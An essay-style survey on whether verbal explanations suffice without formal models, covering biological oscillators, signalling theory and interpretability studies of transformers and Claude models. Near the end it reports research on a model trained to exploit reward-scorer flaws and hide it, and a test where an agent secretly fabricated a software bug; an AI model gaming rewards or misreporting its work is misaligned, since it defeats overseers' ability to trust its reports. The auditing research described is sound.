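Here x is the amount of RNA, y the amount of protein and z the amount of the repressor that the protein helps to make. The production rates are set by a, b and c, and K is the amount of repressor that halves RNA production. The Hill coefficient, n, measures how sharply the repressor acts. When z rises from half of K to twice K, RNA production falls from 67% to 33% of its maximum if n is 1, and from 99.8% to 0.2% if n is 9.

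The loop will oscillate if a small ripple grows as it goes round. Repression turns peaks into troughs, which shifts the ripple by half a cycle. The three stages have to delay it by another half cycle, or a sixth of a cycle each, to bring it back in step. A stage that delays a ripple by a sixth of a cycle also halves its height, so the three stages together reduce it to an eighth. The ripple will die away unless repression magnifies it more than eight times. Near the balance point, a 1% rise in the repressor lowers RNA production by less than n%, so n has to be greater than 8.

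Goodwin ran simulations on an analog computer and concluded that an n of 2 or 3 was enough. J. S. Griffith corrected him in 1968. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report Griffith's threshold as 9, while *The Goodwin Model* (Gonze and Abou-Jaoudé, 2013) gives 8, which agrees with the calculation above. Biologists have often considered such a value unrealistic because it suggests that many repressor molecules must act together on one gene.

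The ripple argument also shows how changes to the mechanism affect the threshold. With four equal stages, each has to delay the ripple by only an eighth of a cycle, and the threshold falls to 4. With two stages, the loop always settles. If one of Goodwin's three molecules decays ten times as fast as the others, the threshold rises to about 24. Gonze and Abou-Jaoudé found another way to get oscillations, in which enzymes attach phosphate groups to several sites on a protein that controls the gene. If these reactions are fast enough, the protein acts as a sharp switch. The parts of the loop that Hardin, Hall and Rosbash proposed were real, but a drawing of the loop could not show whether they were enough to keep the rhythm going.

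Simulations, like verbal arguments, can mislead. Goodwin's model was formal, but he drew the wrong conclusion from it, and Griffith's analysis exposed the error.

### The handicap principle

In 1975 Amotz Zahavi suggested that a peacock's train attracts females because it is a burden. A male that survives with a long train has passed a test, so a female that chooses him can be confident of his quality.

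John Maynard Smith objected in 1976 that a choosy female's sons would inherit their father's burden as well as his quality, and that which mattered more could not be settled by verbal argument. Early models went against Zahavi's idea (Penn and Számadó, 2019, *The Handicap Principle*). In one, any advantage that choosy females gained soon disappeared. Maynard Smith's version, in which daughters inherited their father's quality without his ornament, didn't work either.

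In 1977 Zahavi suggested instead that males adjust their displays to their condition because the same display costs a weak male more than a strong one. In 1990 Alan Grafen built a model of signalling on this assumption and concluded that Zahavi had been right and that honest signals had to be costly and wasteful. Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi, and the handicap principle became the leading explanation of honest signals.

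Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model supports Zahavi's later suggestion but not the handicap principle. To see the difference, suppose males are either strong or weak, and females favour any male that gives a certain signal. A male signals if he gains more fitness from being favoured than he loses by signalling.

| Gain for a strong male | Cost for a strong male | Gain for a weak male | Cost for a weak male | Who signals |
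|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | Both |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | Neither |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 | Strong males only |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 | Strong males only |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Strong males only |

When costs and gains are the same for every male, raising the cost only changes whether all males signal or none do, so it doesn't make the signal honest. The signal becomes honest when weak males would lose more than they gain by cheating, even if signaling costs strong males nothing. It can also be honest when the costs are equal but weak males have less to gain.

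Magnus Enquist had already modelled a case in 1985 where signals are honest even though they take no effort to make. Two animals want the same food, and either can signal that it is strong. A weak animal that bluffs may have to fight a strong one, and this risk can be enough to keep it honest.

The honest males in Grafen's model did bear a cost, but Penn and Számadó trace it to an extra assumption, that the worst males bear none at equilibrium. The assumption is biologically reasonable, but it rules out solutions in which better males signal at no cost. Grafen's companion model of sexual selection didn't answer Maynard Smith's objection either. It treated male quality as an effect of the environment, and choosy females gained by having more offspring, so the question of what their sons inherited didn't arise. When Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson later made females' fitness depend on whether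 their mates survived the costs of display, they found an honest equilibrium only if females didn't bear those costs.

A later paper, *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, adds that proving an honest equilibrium exists doesn't rule out dishonest ones. It also cites evidence that a peacock's train doesn't hinder his movement, and that males with longer trains can take off faster.

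Part of this dispute is about names. Grafen thought his version was what Zahavi had mainly meant, and someone who accepts that could still call it a handicap model. Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, propose replacing the idea of a handicap with one of balanced investment. Suppose a male's fitness is what he invests in survival multiplied by what he invests in attracting mates. A male with 10 units to invest has a fitness of 25 if he splits them evenly and 9 if he splits them nine to one. A male with 20 units does best by investing 10 in each, so males with more to invest have larger displays without wasting anything.

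Zahavi's original verbal argument failed when people modelled it, but Grafen's mathematics then helped a mistaken idea to spread. "Cost" could mean the cost to an honest male, the cost to a cheat, or the added cost of each increase in the display. Grafen used the third meaning in his equations but the first in his verbal summary. A reader who trusted the mathematics without checking what its terms meant would have become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

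### Radios, verbal logic and the age of the Earth

Some biologists want their field to rely much more on formal models. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagines colleagues trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. They buy many working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory finds that the radio needs its long metal aerial, and another that it needs a graphite part instead. They argue about which is more important until someone discovers the switch between the two.

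Eventually the biologists have a list of every component and connection, and can replace a component that has burnt out. But they can't repair a radio whose components are intact and only need tuning, because the settings don't show in the components' appearance or connections. Lazebnik thought engineers could do this because they have a standard language that includes quantities, and he wanted biologists to learn one too.

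The comparison with tuning is apt because a Goodwin loop with an n of 2 looks the same in a drawing as one with an n of 9, but only the second can oscillate. However, the radio story is a thought experiment, and an engineer starts with knowledge of how people design radios. Kamoun objected in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?* (2017) that biologists can change an organism by editing its genome without understanding the organism deeply. Like the people who improved the wheel in Lille, they can make progress by trial and error if testing is easy, but this doesn't give them a gears-level understanding.

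In *Not Just a Theory*, Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014) make a more modest case for mathematics, arguing that a model can test whether a verbal conclusion follows from its assumptions, just as an experiment can test whether a prediction is true. Biologists had long assumed that altruism would evolve more easily if animals stayed near their birthplace, because their neighbours would be relatives. A simple model by Peter Taylor showed that staying nearby isn't enough, because relatives who live close together also compete. In his model, the harm from competition exactly cancelled the benefit of helping.

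Models have also exposed gaps in explanations of sex. If every female has two surviving offspring, an asexual female has two daughters while a sexual one has a daughter and a son. The number of asexual females therefore doubles each generation relative to the sexual ones. Sex is often said to make up for this by producing more varied offspring, but Servedio and colleagues note that sex doesn't always increase variation, and that more variation doesn't always raise fitness.

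For example, suppose two genes each add 1 to an animal's size or subtract 1. If half the population has two plus versions and the other half has two minus versions, the variance in size is 4. Once mating has thoroughly mixed the genes, half the animals have one of each and the variance falls to 2. But if half the population starts with a plus at the first gene and a minus at the second, and the other half has the reverse, all the animals are the same size, and mixing raises the variance from 0 to 2. So the fact that sex mixes genes doesn't imply that it increases variation.

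A model can also lead to a better explanation. Female stalk-eyed flies prefer males with long eye stalks. Some males carry a "cheating" X chromosome, which gets passed on to more than its fair share of offspring. Researchers suggested that long stalks showed a male had a Y chromosome that resisted the cheating X. A model showed that females with this preference would do worse than females without it, but that the preference could evolve if long stalks were closely linked to a normal X chromosome. Later work found that the genes for stalk length and cheating were linked on the X.

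Servedio and colleagues don't claim that such a model shows what happens in nature. That depends on whether its important assumptions are true, which biologists have to test through experiments and observation.

Gunawardena wants biologists to use formal and informal models together. An informal model can leave details in the background until they matter. For example, biologists can often ignore whether a protein comes from a chicken or a fly. A formal model contains only what someone puts into it, and a small change in its assumptions may change its conclusions, but it is much better for careful deduction. If a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, and half the students tested at Harvard, MIT and Princeton got the problem wrong.

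People can also trust bad assumptions too much when they are part of a formal model. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the rate at which the Earth would cool to calculate that it was about 100 million years old. Darwin had estimated that one geological formation alone was about 300 million years old, and natural selection seemed to need even longer. Darwin withdrew his rough estimate, and many scientists preferred Kelvin's. But the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin had left out radioactive heat, which nobody knew about, and assumed that the interior was solid, so that heat could move through it only slowly. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that the Earth could be far older if heat moved more easily deep inside it. Perry could change this assumption because Kelvin had stated it clearly.

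Gunawardena gives a more speculative example from 1963, when the biologist Ernst Mayr wrote that it was futile to look for the same genes in distantly related animals. Biologists later gave a fly a chicken gene that helps to organise the body, and it did much of what the fly's own gene does. Gunawardena suspects that Mayr had taken population genetics too seriously. Its models track gene frequencies but leave out how genes build an organism, so they couldn't show which genes distant species share. Gunawardena offers no direct evidence that this was Mayr's reason.

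### Are feedback and populations the problem?

These cases suggest that words are enough to explain mechanisms that work step by step, but not feedback or populations. Bechtel and Abrahamsen support the point about feedback, because they think researchers can often follow a sequence of steps on paper or in their heads but need computation to explain oscillations and other complex changes over time.

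| Case | Type | What words could settle |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying DNA** | Steps | How copying works, but not how the strands untwist fast enough |
| **Lac repressor** | Steps | When the genes are on, and what each mutation does |
| **Lactose pump** | Feedback | Why two states are possible, but not when |
| **Fly clock** | Feedback | The likely parts, but not whether they would keep cycling |
| **Blending** | Population | That blending removes variation, but not whether enough would remain |
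| **Handicaps** | Population | Very little |
| **Altruism among neighbours** | Population | That neighbours are often relatives, but not whether helping them pays |

Words can sometimes explain a loop. The Krebs cycle, by which cells extract energy from food, is a loop of reactions. Biochemists struggled to arrange the reactions in a line until they joined the ends. They didn't need equations for this, because each reaction still leads to the next. A thermostat uses negative feedback, but one sentence is enough to explain why a room's temperature goes up and down. The heater responds late, so the room gets a little too warm before it switches off and a little too cool before it switches on. A thermostat is easier to explain than Goodwin's loop because it switches completely on or off, so its response is clearly sharp enough to keep the temperature oscillating.

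The biggest exception for populations is natural selection. Servedio and colleagues class Darwin's theory as a verbal model. If animals differ, their offspring resemble them and some types leave more offspring, those types will become more common. Darwin could establish the direction of this change in words, but he had trouble working out how much variation would survive and how much time selection needed.

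Explaining some step-by-step mechanisms also requires numbers. When a cell copies DNA, the correct base fits better than a wrong one, but that alone doesn't explain why mistakes are so rare. In 1974 John Hopfield showed how a cell could reduce errors by using energy to check the same match again. If one check lets through 1 wrong unit in 100, two independent checks let through 1 in 10,000. The idea is easy to put into words, but you have to compare the error rates to see why it is needed.

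A better rule is that words are enough when the answer depends on which parts are connected and in what order, or when every influence pushes the same way. They become unreliable when influences oppose each other and the answer depends on which is stronger. For example, blending inheritance removes variation while mutation adds it, living near relatives provides both allies and competitors, and repression in Goodwin's loop amplifies a ripple that the other stages shrink. Feedback loops and populations often involve opposing influences, which may be why they caused so much trouble for verbal reasoning.

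This rule fits the cases partly because it was made to fit them, and anyone could explain away a counterexample by finding an opposing influence afterwards. To test it fairly, someone would have to mark the opposing influences in a set of diagrams before learning which verbal predictions had failed.

### Learning systems

Selection processes share the features that made verbal reasoning unreliable in these cases. Evolution acts on populations. Gradient descent is a feedback process, since each change to the network alters the slope that determines the next change. Both involve opposing influences. In the linear model of modularity, for instance, a penalty on connections favoured tangled designs while changing goals favoured modular ones. Wentworth can therefore give the objector part of an answer, because these features are a reason why explaining what selection produces might differ from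 explaining how a heart pumps blood.

It is a reason to want quantities and clear conditions, but not necessarily formal proofs. Fisher's argument about blending takes one line, and the ripple argument is mostly words with a few numbers. Both have explicit conditions and are easy to adapt when those conditions change, so they support the shape claim better than the proof claim.

A finished neural network may be easier to describe than the process that trained it. Many networks pass an input through a fixed series of layers, and a person might be able to explain the steps in words, as with the lac repressor. But each step can combine thousands of positive and negative contributions, and the output may again depend on their sizes. A language model also takes its own earlier words as input when it generates text, which creates a feedback loop.

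Even a mechanism that is easy to explain can be hard to discover. *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?* describes how Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a microprocessor. Engineers understood the chip completely, but the methods didn't reveal how it worked.

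## Neural network mechanisms found without a formal theory

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. They have succeeded with some trained networks without a general theory of what training produces, whereas Jonas and Kording failed with a microprocessor. Interpretability research is a better test of Wentworth's claim than molecular biology is, because it is about the systems he had most in mind.

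### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. This means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Their attention layers move information between positions in the input, and their other layers process the information at each position. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

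By studying the finished network's weights and activity, they worked out how it adds. It turns each number into an angle, as a clock does. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the angle's cosine and sine. The next layers combine the two numbers using standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

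The last step gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The first identity gives a cosine of 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0, and the second gives a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with that cosine and sine is 90°, or 3 o'clock, which matches 10 + 5 = 3 on a clock.

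A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is off by 112/113 of a full turn, so it scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network adds the scores from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is wrong by 8 scores only 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablations, removing or replacing parts of the network and measuring the effect. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

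| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| **None** | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines** | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Replace the output scores with a sum of the five cosine waves** | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Keep only the cosine and sine directions for the five frequencies** | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Remove those ten directions and keep everything else** | 5.27 |

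Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Some replacements improved the network, presumably because they removed leftovers from memorising.

The account has gears in Wentworth's sense, since it predicts what someone will find inside the network and what will happen if they remove it. It is less helpful to someone who wants to avoid mathematics, because Nanda and colleagues describe the mechanism with a set of equations, even though they had no theory of why training would produce it.

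Multiplication is a clearer example of mathematics revealing gears. When researchers looked for the same waves in networks that multiply modulo a prime, they found nearly every frequency in use and concluded that multiplication relied on a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had used the wrong waves. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, or 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. In the paper's analysis of a network by exponents instead of by the numbers themselves, only a few frequencies mattered. This fits Wentworth's reply to Ngo that a system often looks messy because someone has described it the wrong way.

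### The same circle with a different algorithm

Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar results with other primes, depths and amounts of data. But in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that a small change to the network could produce a different algorithm. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had constant attention, so it gave both numbers the same weight whatever they were. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles and learned to add perfectly.

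The standard network used the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The network with constant attention used the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, so they call its algorithm the Pizza. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 12 and 2 is in the direction of 1, as is the midpoint between 11 and 3. The midpoint between 6 and 8 is in the direction of 7, directly opposite 1. All three pairs add up to 2, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 1 and 7. The network can therefore find the sum by finding the line.

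The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. Both 4 + 10 and 3 + 9 have their midpoint at the centre, which lies on every line, although the first sum is 2 and the second is 12. The formulas for the scores reflect this weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle of numbers in the network with constant attention. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, so an account of the wrong algorithm can fit quite well. Accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

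Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at different points between constant and fully variable. Networks with mostly constant attention used the Pizza and those with mostly variable attention used the Clock, with a fairly sharp switch between them. Their explanation is that the Clock has to multiply one number's cosine by the other's, which variable attention can do, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which rectified units can easily compute. In wider networks, the switch came when attention was more variable. They suspect that extra width helps the other layers more than it helps attention.

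Only 34% of the one-layer networks used circles, and only 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these networks for later.

On the four questions for proof-shaped arguments, the first account did well on terms but poorly on conditions. It didn't list variable attention as a condition, though a careful reader might have guessed from the multiplication step that attention mattered. The account was still easy to adapt. Zhong and colleagues kept the circle and replaced only the steps after it. They found the missing condition by experiment, much as crystals and picture frames revealed the assumptions missing from Cauchy's proof.

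### Two steps inside a language model

Explaining the addition network took a lot of manual work, and language models are far larger. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so they trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million features. These features are rarely active and often correspond to something people can name, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features affected one another and the output, removed the minor ones, and grouped similar features by hand.

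In one example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that it had both worked out the state first and memorised the answer. One path went from Dallas to Texas and then, together with features for "capital", to Austin. Another went directly from Dallas to Austin.

To check the graph, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model answered with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered Sacramento.

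The researchers found planning in a similar way. The model had to write a second line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

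These explanations are mostly in words. In 2022 Wentworth dismissed interpreting a structure as an ordinary phrase unless a clear mathematical structure came with it. The label "Texas" was good enough to predict Sacramento, which counts against his view for this sort of question. But the label is rough, because one of the Texas features responds to law and government in Texas. That made no difference here but might matter for another prompt.

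Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. They also contain error nodes, which mark what the features failed to reproduce, much as empty boxes mark the gaps in Craver's mechanism sketches.

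### A workspace for unspoken words

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They borrowed the idea of a workspace from global workspace theory in neuroscience. In that theory, the brain does most of its work in separate specialised processes, and a person can report information or reason with it only once it enters a workspace that many processes share.

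To look for something similar in language models, they measured which words the model's internal state at each layer made it more likely to say. A small change to the state at one layer changes the state at the last layer, and the ratio between the two is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian. They averaged it over positions in 1,000 passages of text:

J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

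Multiplying a state by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out words that the model could output in many contexts, not just the current one. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers for a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts that needed a similar unstated step, such swaps gave the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

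Swapping the intermediate concepts, such as the animals, took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model represents the animal before it gets to the number. If swapping the animals had worked only because the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also used a different method to find the representation of each intermediate concept, then split each representation into the part the lens could express and the remainder. The first part usually contained only 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the first part fixed, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time.

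Other tasks didn't depend on these words. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten strongest words at each position ruined multi-step reasoning but barely affected multiple-choice tests of knowledge. The model also coped better with maths problems when it could write out its working.

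The swaps often failed. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country, month, animal or number with another in 16 kinds of question, and got the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were weak in the lens before the swap. The lens can only express concepts that are single items in the model's vocabulary, and it lists words without showing how they relate to each other. Some of its lists make no sense. The researchers also can't predict whether a new task will use the workspace, so their account, like the first account of modular addition, doesn't fully specify when it applies.

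Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one.

### How complete an explanation needs to be

After many case studies, Lindsey and colleagues concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. Such a graph might be like Appel and Haken's proof, which is complete but too long for anyone to follow. A shorter account would leave out causes that might matter in another case.

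How much researchers should leave out of an explanation depends partly on its purpose. Guaranteeing that a model is safe requires a nearly complete explanation. Lindsey and colleagues consider the gaps in their understanding far too large for this. If they searched a model for dangerous reasoning and found none, that would be only slight evidence of safety, because their method could easily have missed it. They hope to close the gaps by improving the method, while other researchers want formal checks on how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for.

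People can catch some problems with much less. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" kept appearing in the lens, even when the prompt was a simple multiplication, and never appeared in a comparison model without this training. Yet the workspace accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in a model's activity. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and an auditor who didn't might have overlooked two ordinary words in a long list.

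Researchers also disagree about what counts as good evidence. A March 2024 note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* suggests that qualitative research may be more central to interpretability than researchers are used to in other fields. Lindsey and colleagues take a similar view, and compare their tools to a microscope, whose value depends on what people discover with it. Qualitative research suits a young field that is still looking for the right concepts, but Zhong's results show the risk of relying on a few well-chosen examples. Someone who had studied only standard transformers could have found the Clock every time and concluded that networks in general add this way.

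### A popular explanation that failed

Informal reasoning did worse at explaining batch normalisation, which engineers use to make networks train faster and more reliably. For each unit in a layer, the method takes the unit's values across a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The network then rescales and shifts the results by amounts it learns in training.

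Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 and said it worked by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. Every time training changes one layer, the next layer receives different inputs and has to readjust. Normalising the inputs should keep them stable, so that each layer has less readjusting to do. Many people accepted this explanation, which is easy to picture, but *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) notes that nobody had rigorously shown that it was correct.

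In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation helps by making each layer's inputs more stable. They added random noise after each normalising step in a network and kept changing the noise's mean and variance, so every layer received different inputs at each step of training. The noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than one without it, though its inputs were less stable than either's. The same noise stopped a network without batch normalisation from training at all. So unstable inputs can do harm, but batch normalisation must help in some way other than by stabilising them.

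A defender could have replied that the mean and variance of the inputs were the wrong thing to measure. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) argues that internal covariate shift was defined too vaguely to be easily disproved. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried another definition, closer to the original idea that each layer has to readjust. They calculated the slope of the loss for one layer's weights, updated all the earlier layers, and calculated it again. The difference measures how much the earlier layers had changed that layer's task. Networks with batch normalisation often had more of this shift. A 25-layer network without nonlinear units had almost none until the researchers added batch normalisation. The slopes before and after the update then became almost unrelated, but the network trained much better.

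Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that its slope changes less from one point to the next. For example, if the loss is ½βθ², its slope is βθ, and a gradient descent step of size η changes θ to (1 − ηβ)θ. This moves θ towards the minimum at zero only if η is less than 2/β. With β = 10, the step size has to be below 0.2, but with β = 1 it can be almost 2. Smoother losses therefore allow larger steps and faster training.

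Early in training, the slope of the loss along a step changed almost 100 times less with batch normalisation than without it. Santurkar and colleagues also tried other ways of normalising. These made the inputs less stable than in an ordinary network, but they smoothed the loss and sped up training about as much as batch normalisation did.

They proved that batch normalisation has this smoothing effect under certain conditions. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) presents a related result, which applies, for example, when the learned scaling factor is smaller than the standard deviation of the unit's values. Normalising divides the values by their standard deviation and multiplies them by the scaling factor, which does roughly the same to the slopes. If the standard deviation is 4 and the factor is 1, the slopes shrink to about a quarter. If the factor is larger than the standard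 deviation, this argument gives no reason to expect smoothing.

An experiment refuted the old explanation that batch normalisation works by reducing covariate shift, and no theorem was needed. But until someone defined "covariate shift", supporters of that explanation could have kept changing what they meant by it, so the case supports Wentworth's demand for precision. Engineers didn't need the right explanation to use batch normalisation, which was already standard in most networks by 2018.

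### Explaining a network and explaining its training

The modular addition, Dallas and spider examples are mainly about how particular trained networks work, while the batch normalisation example is about training. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, researchers can use mechanistic interpretability to study either how a network processes information or how it learned to do so.

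The same case can be much better understood in one way than in the other:

| Case | How the trained network works | Why training produces it |
|---|---|---|
| **Modular addition** | Equations that survive ablations | Partly understood: which algorithm appears depends on attention, and generalising depends on pressure for small weights |
| **Dallas and Austin** | Two paths, which researchers checked by swapping features | No explanation |
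| **Workspace** | Unspoken words that affect some tasks and not others | A suggestion about why it would be useful |

Nanda and colleagues used their account of addition to study training. They removed the five frequencies from the network at each stage of training and measured how well it still did on the training examples. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorising. From then until about 9,400 passes, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. By about 14,000 passes, it had lost the memorised answers and its accuracy on new pairs had risen sharply. They think weight decay drove this change, because the circular method needs smaller weights than memorising.

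This explanation has testable conditions. The networks never generalised without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and they generalised without a delay when they had enough training data. But Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when the change would come. A preference for small weights also doesn't explain by itself why training would find the Clock rather than the Pizza. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that only two families of circuit matter for the loss in modular addition, one that generalises and one that memorises. Given Zhong's results, researchers also have to compare different ways of generalising. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) develops a theory for simpler networks that add several numbers, but acknowledges that fully explaining how a transformer does it is still hard.

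Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the workspace's shared format is useful because it lets a network write a result once and use it in many places. Like the informal explanation of modularity, this describes a benefit but doesn't show how training would select for such a format, or in which networks.

Still, they used their informal account to design a new kind of training. They reasoned that if a model thinks with words it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it behaves there. They took transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it to answer with principles that suited the situation. Then they tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to report on the progress of an AI agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. The model's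 average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Suppressing 176 words about ethics and reflection in the trained model raised the score to 0.22, but doing the same in the original model made no difference. In a second test, deception fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppressing similar words reversed only part of the improvement.

An account without a theorem led to a training method that worked, which is the kind of use Wentworth had in mind for gears. It's a single experiment on one model, and we can't tell from the account how far the method will extend to other models.

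Wentworth's claim was about why selection produces certain properties across a class of systems, so explaining one network is only partial evidence against it. The Dallas and spider experiments are good evidence that people can have gears-level understanding of a trained network without a proof and with hardly any equations. They don't indicate whether the next network will work the same way, and the Pizza algorithm shows that it may not.

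Explanations of training have a mixed record. Covariate shift was a poor explanation, while those based on weight decay and attention have held up better so far. Neither of these is a proof, but researchers could vary the weight decay, the amount of data and the share of attention one at a time and see where each explanation failed. They could not test covariate shift this way until Santurkar and colleagues decided what to measure.

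## Turning an explanation of a network into a proof or an estimate

Ablations and swaps can expose a bad explanation, but a wrong explanation can still fit a network fairly well, as the Clock formula did for a network that used the Pizza algorithm. A stricter test is to use the explanation to prove something about the network.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They judge the explanation by how close this bound is to the real accuracy and how much calculation the proof takes.

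A proof's length matters because anyone can prove the exact accuracy of a small network without understanding it. If a network reads four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. The record of those runs is a proof, but like Appel and Haken's list of cases, it doesn't explain much. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly notes that, for a single input, a record of every step in the calculation proves the output but is rarely illuminating.

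Trying every input also soon becomes impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. A shorter proof needs a reason why many cases must turn out the same way, and a good explanation provides one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the tightness of the bound to measure an explanation's accuracy and the shortness of the proof to measure its simplicity. Shorter proofs tend to give looser bounds, so an explanation is better if it gives a tighter bound with the same amount of calculation, or the same bound with less.

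### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to report the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

The explanation is that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. If the input contains 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the rest, so the network still outputs 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

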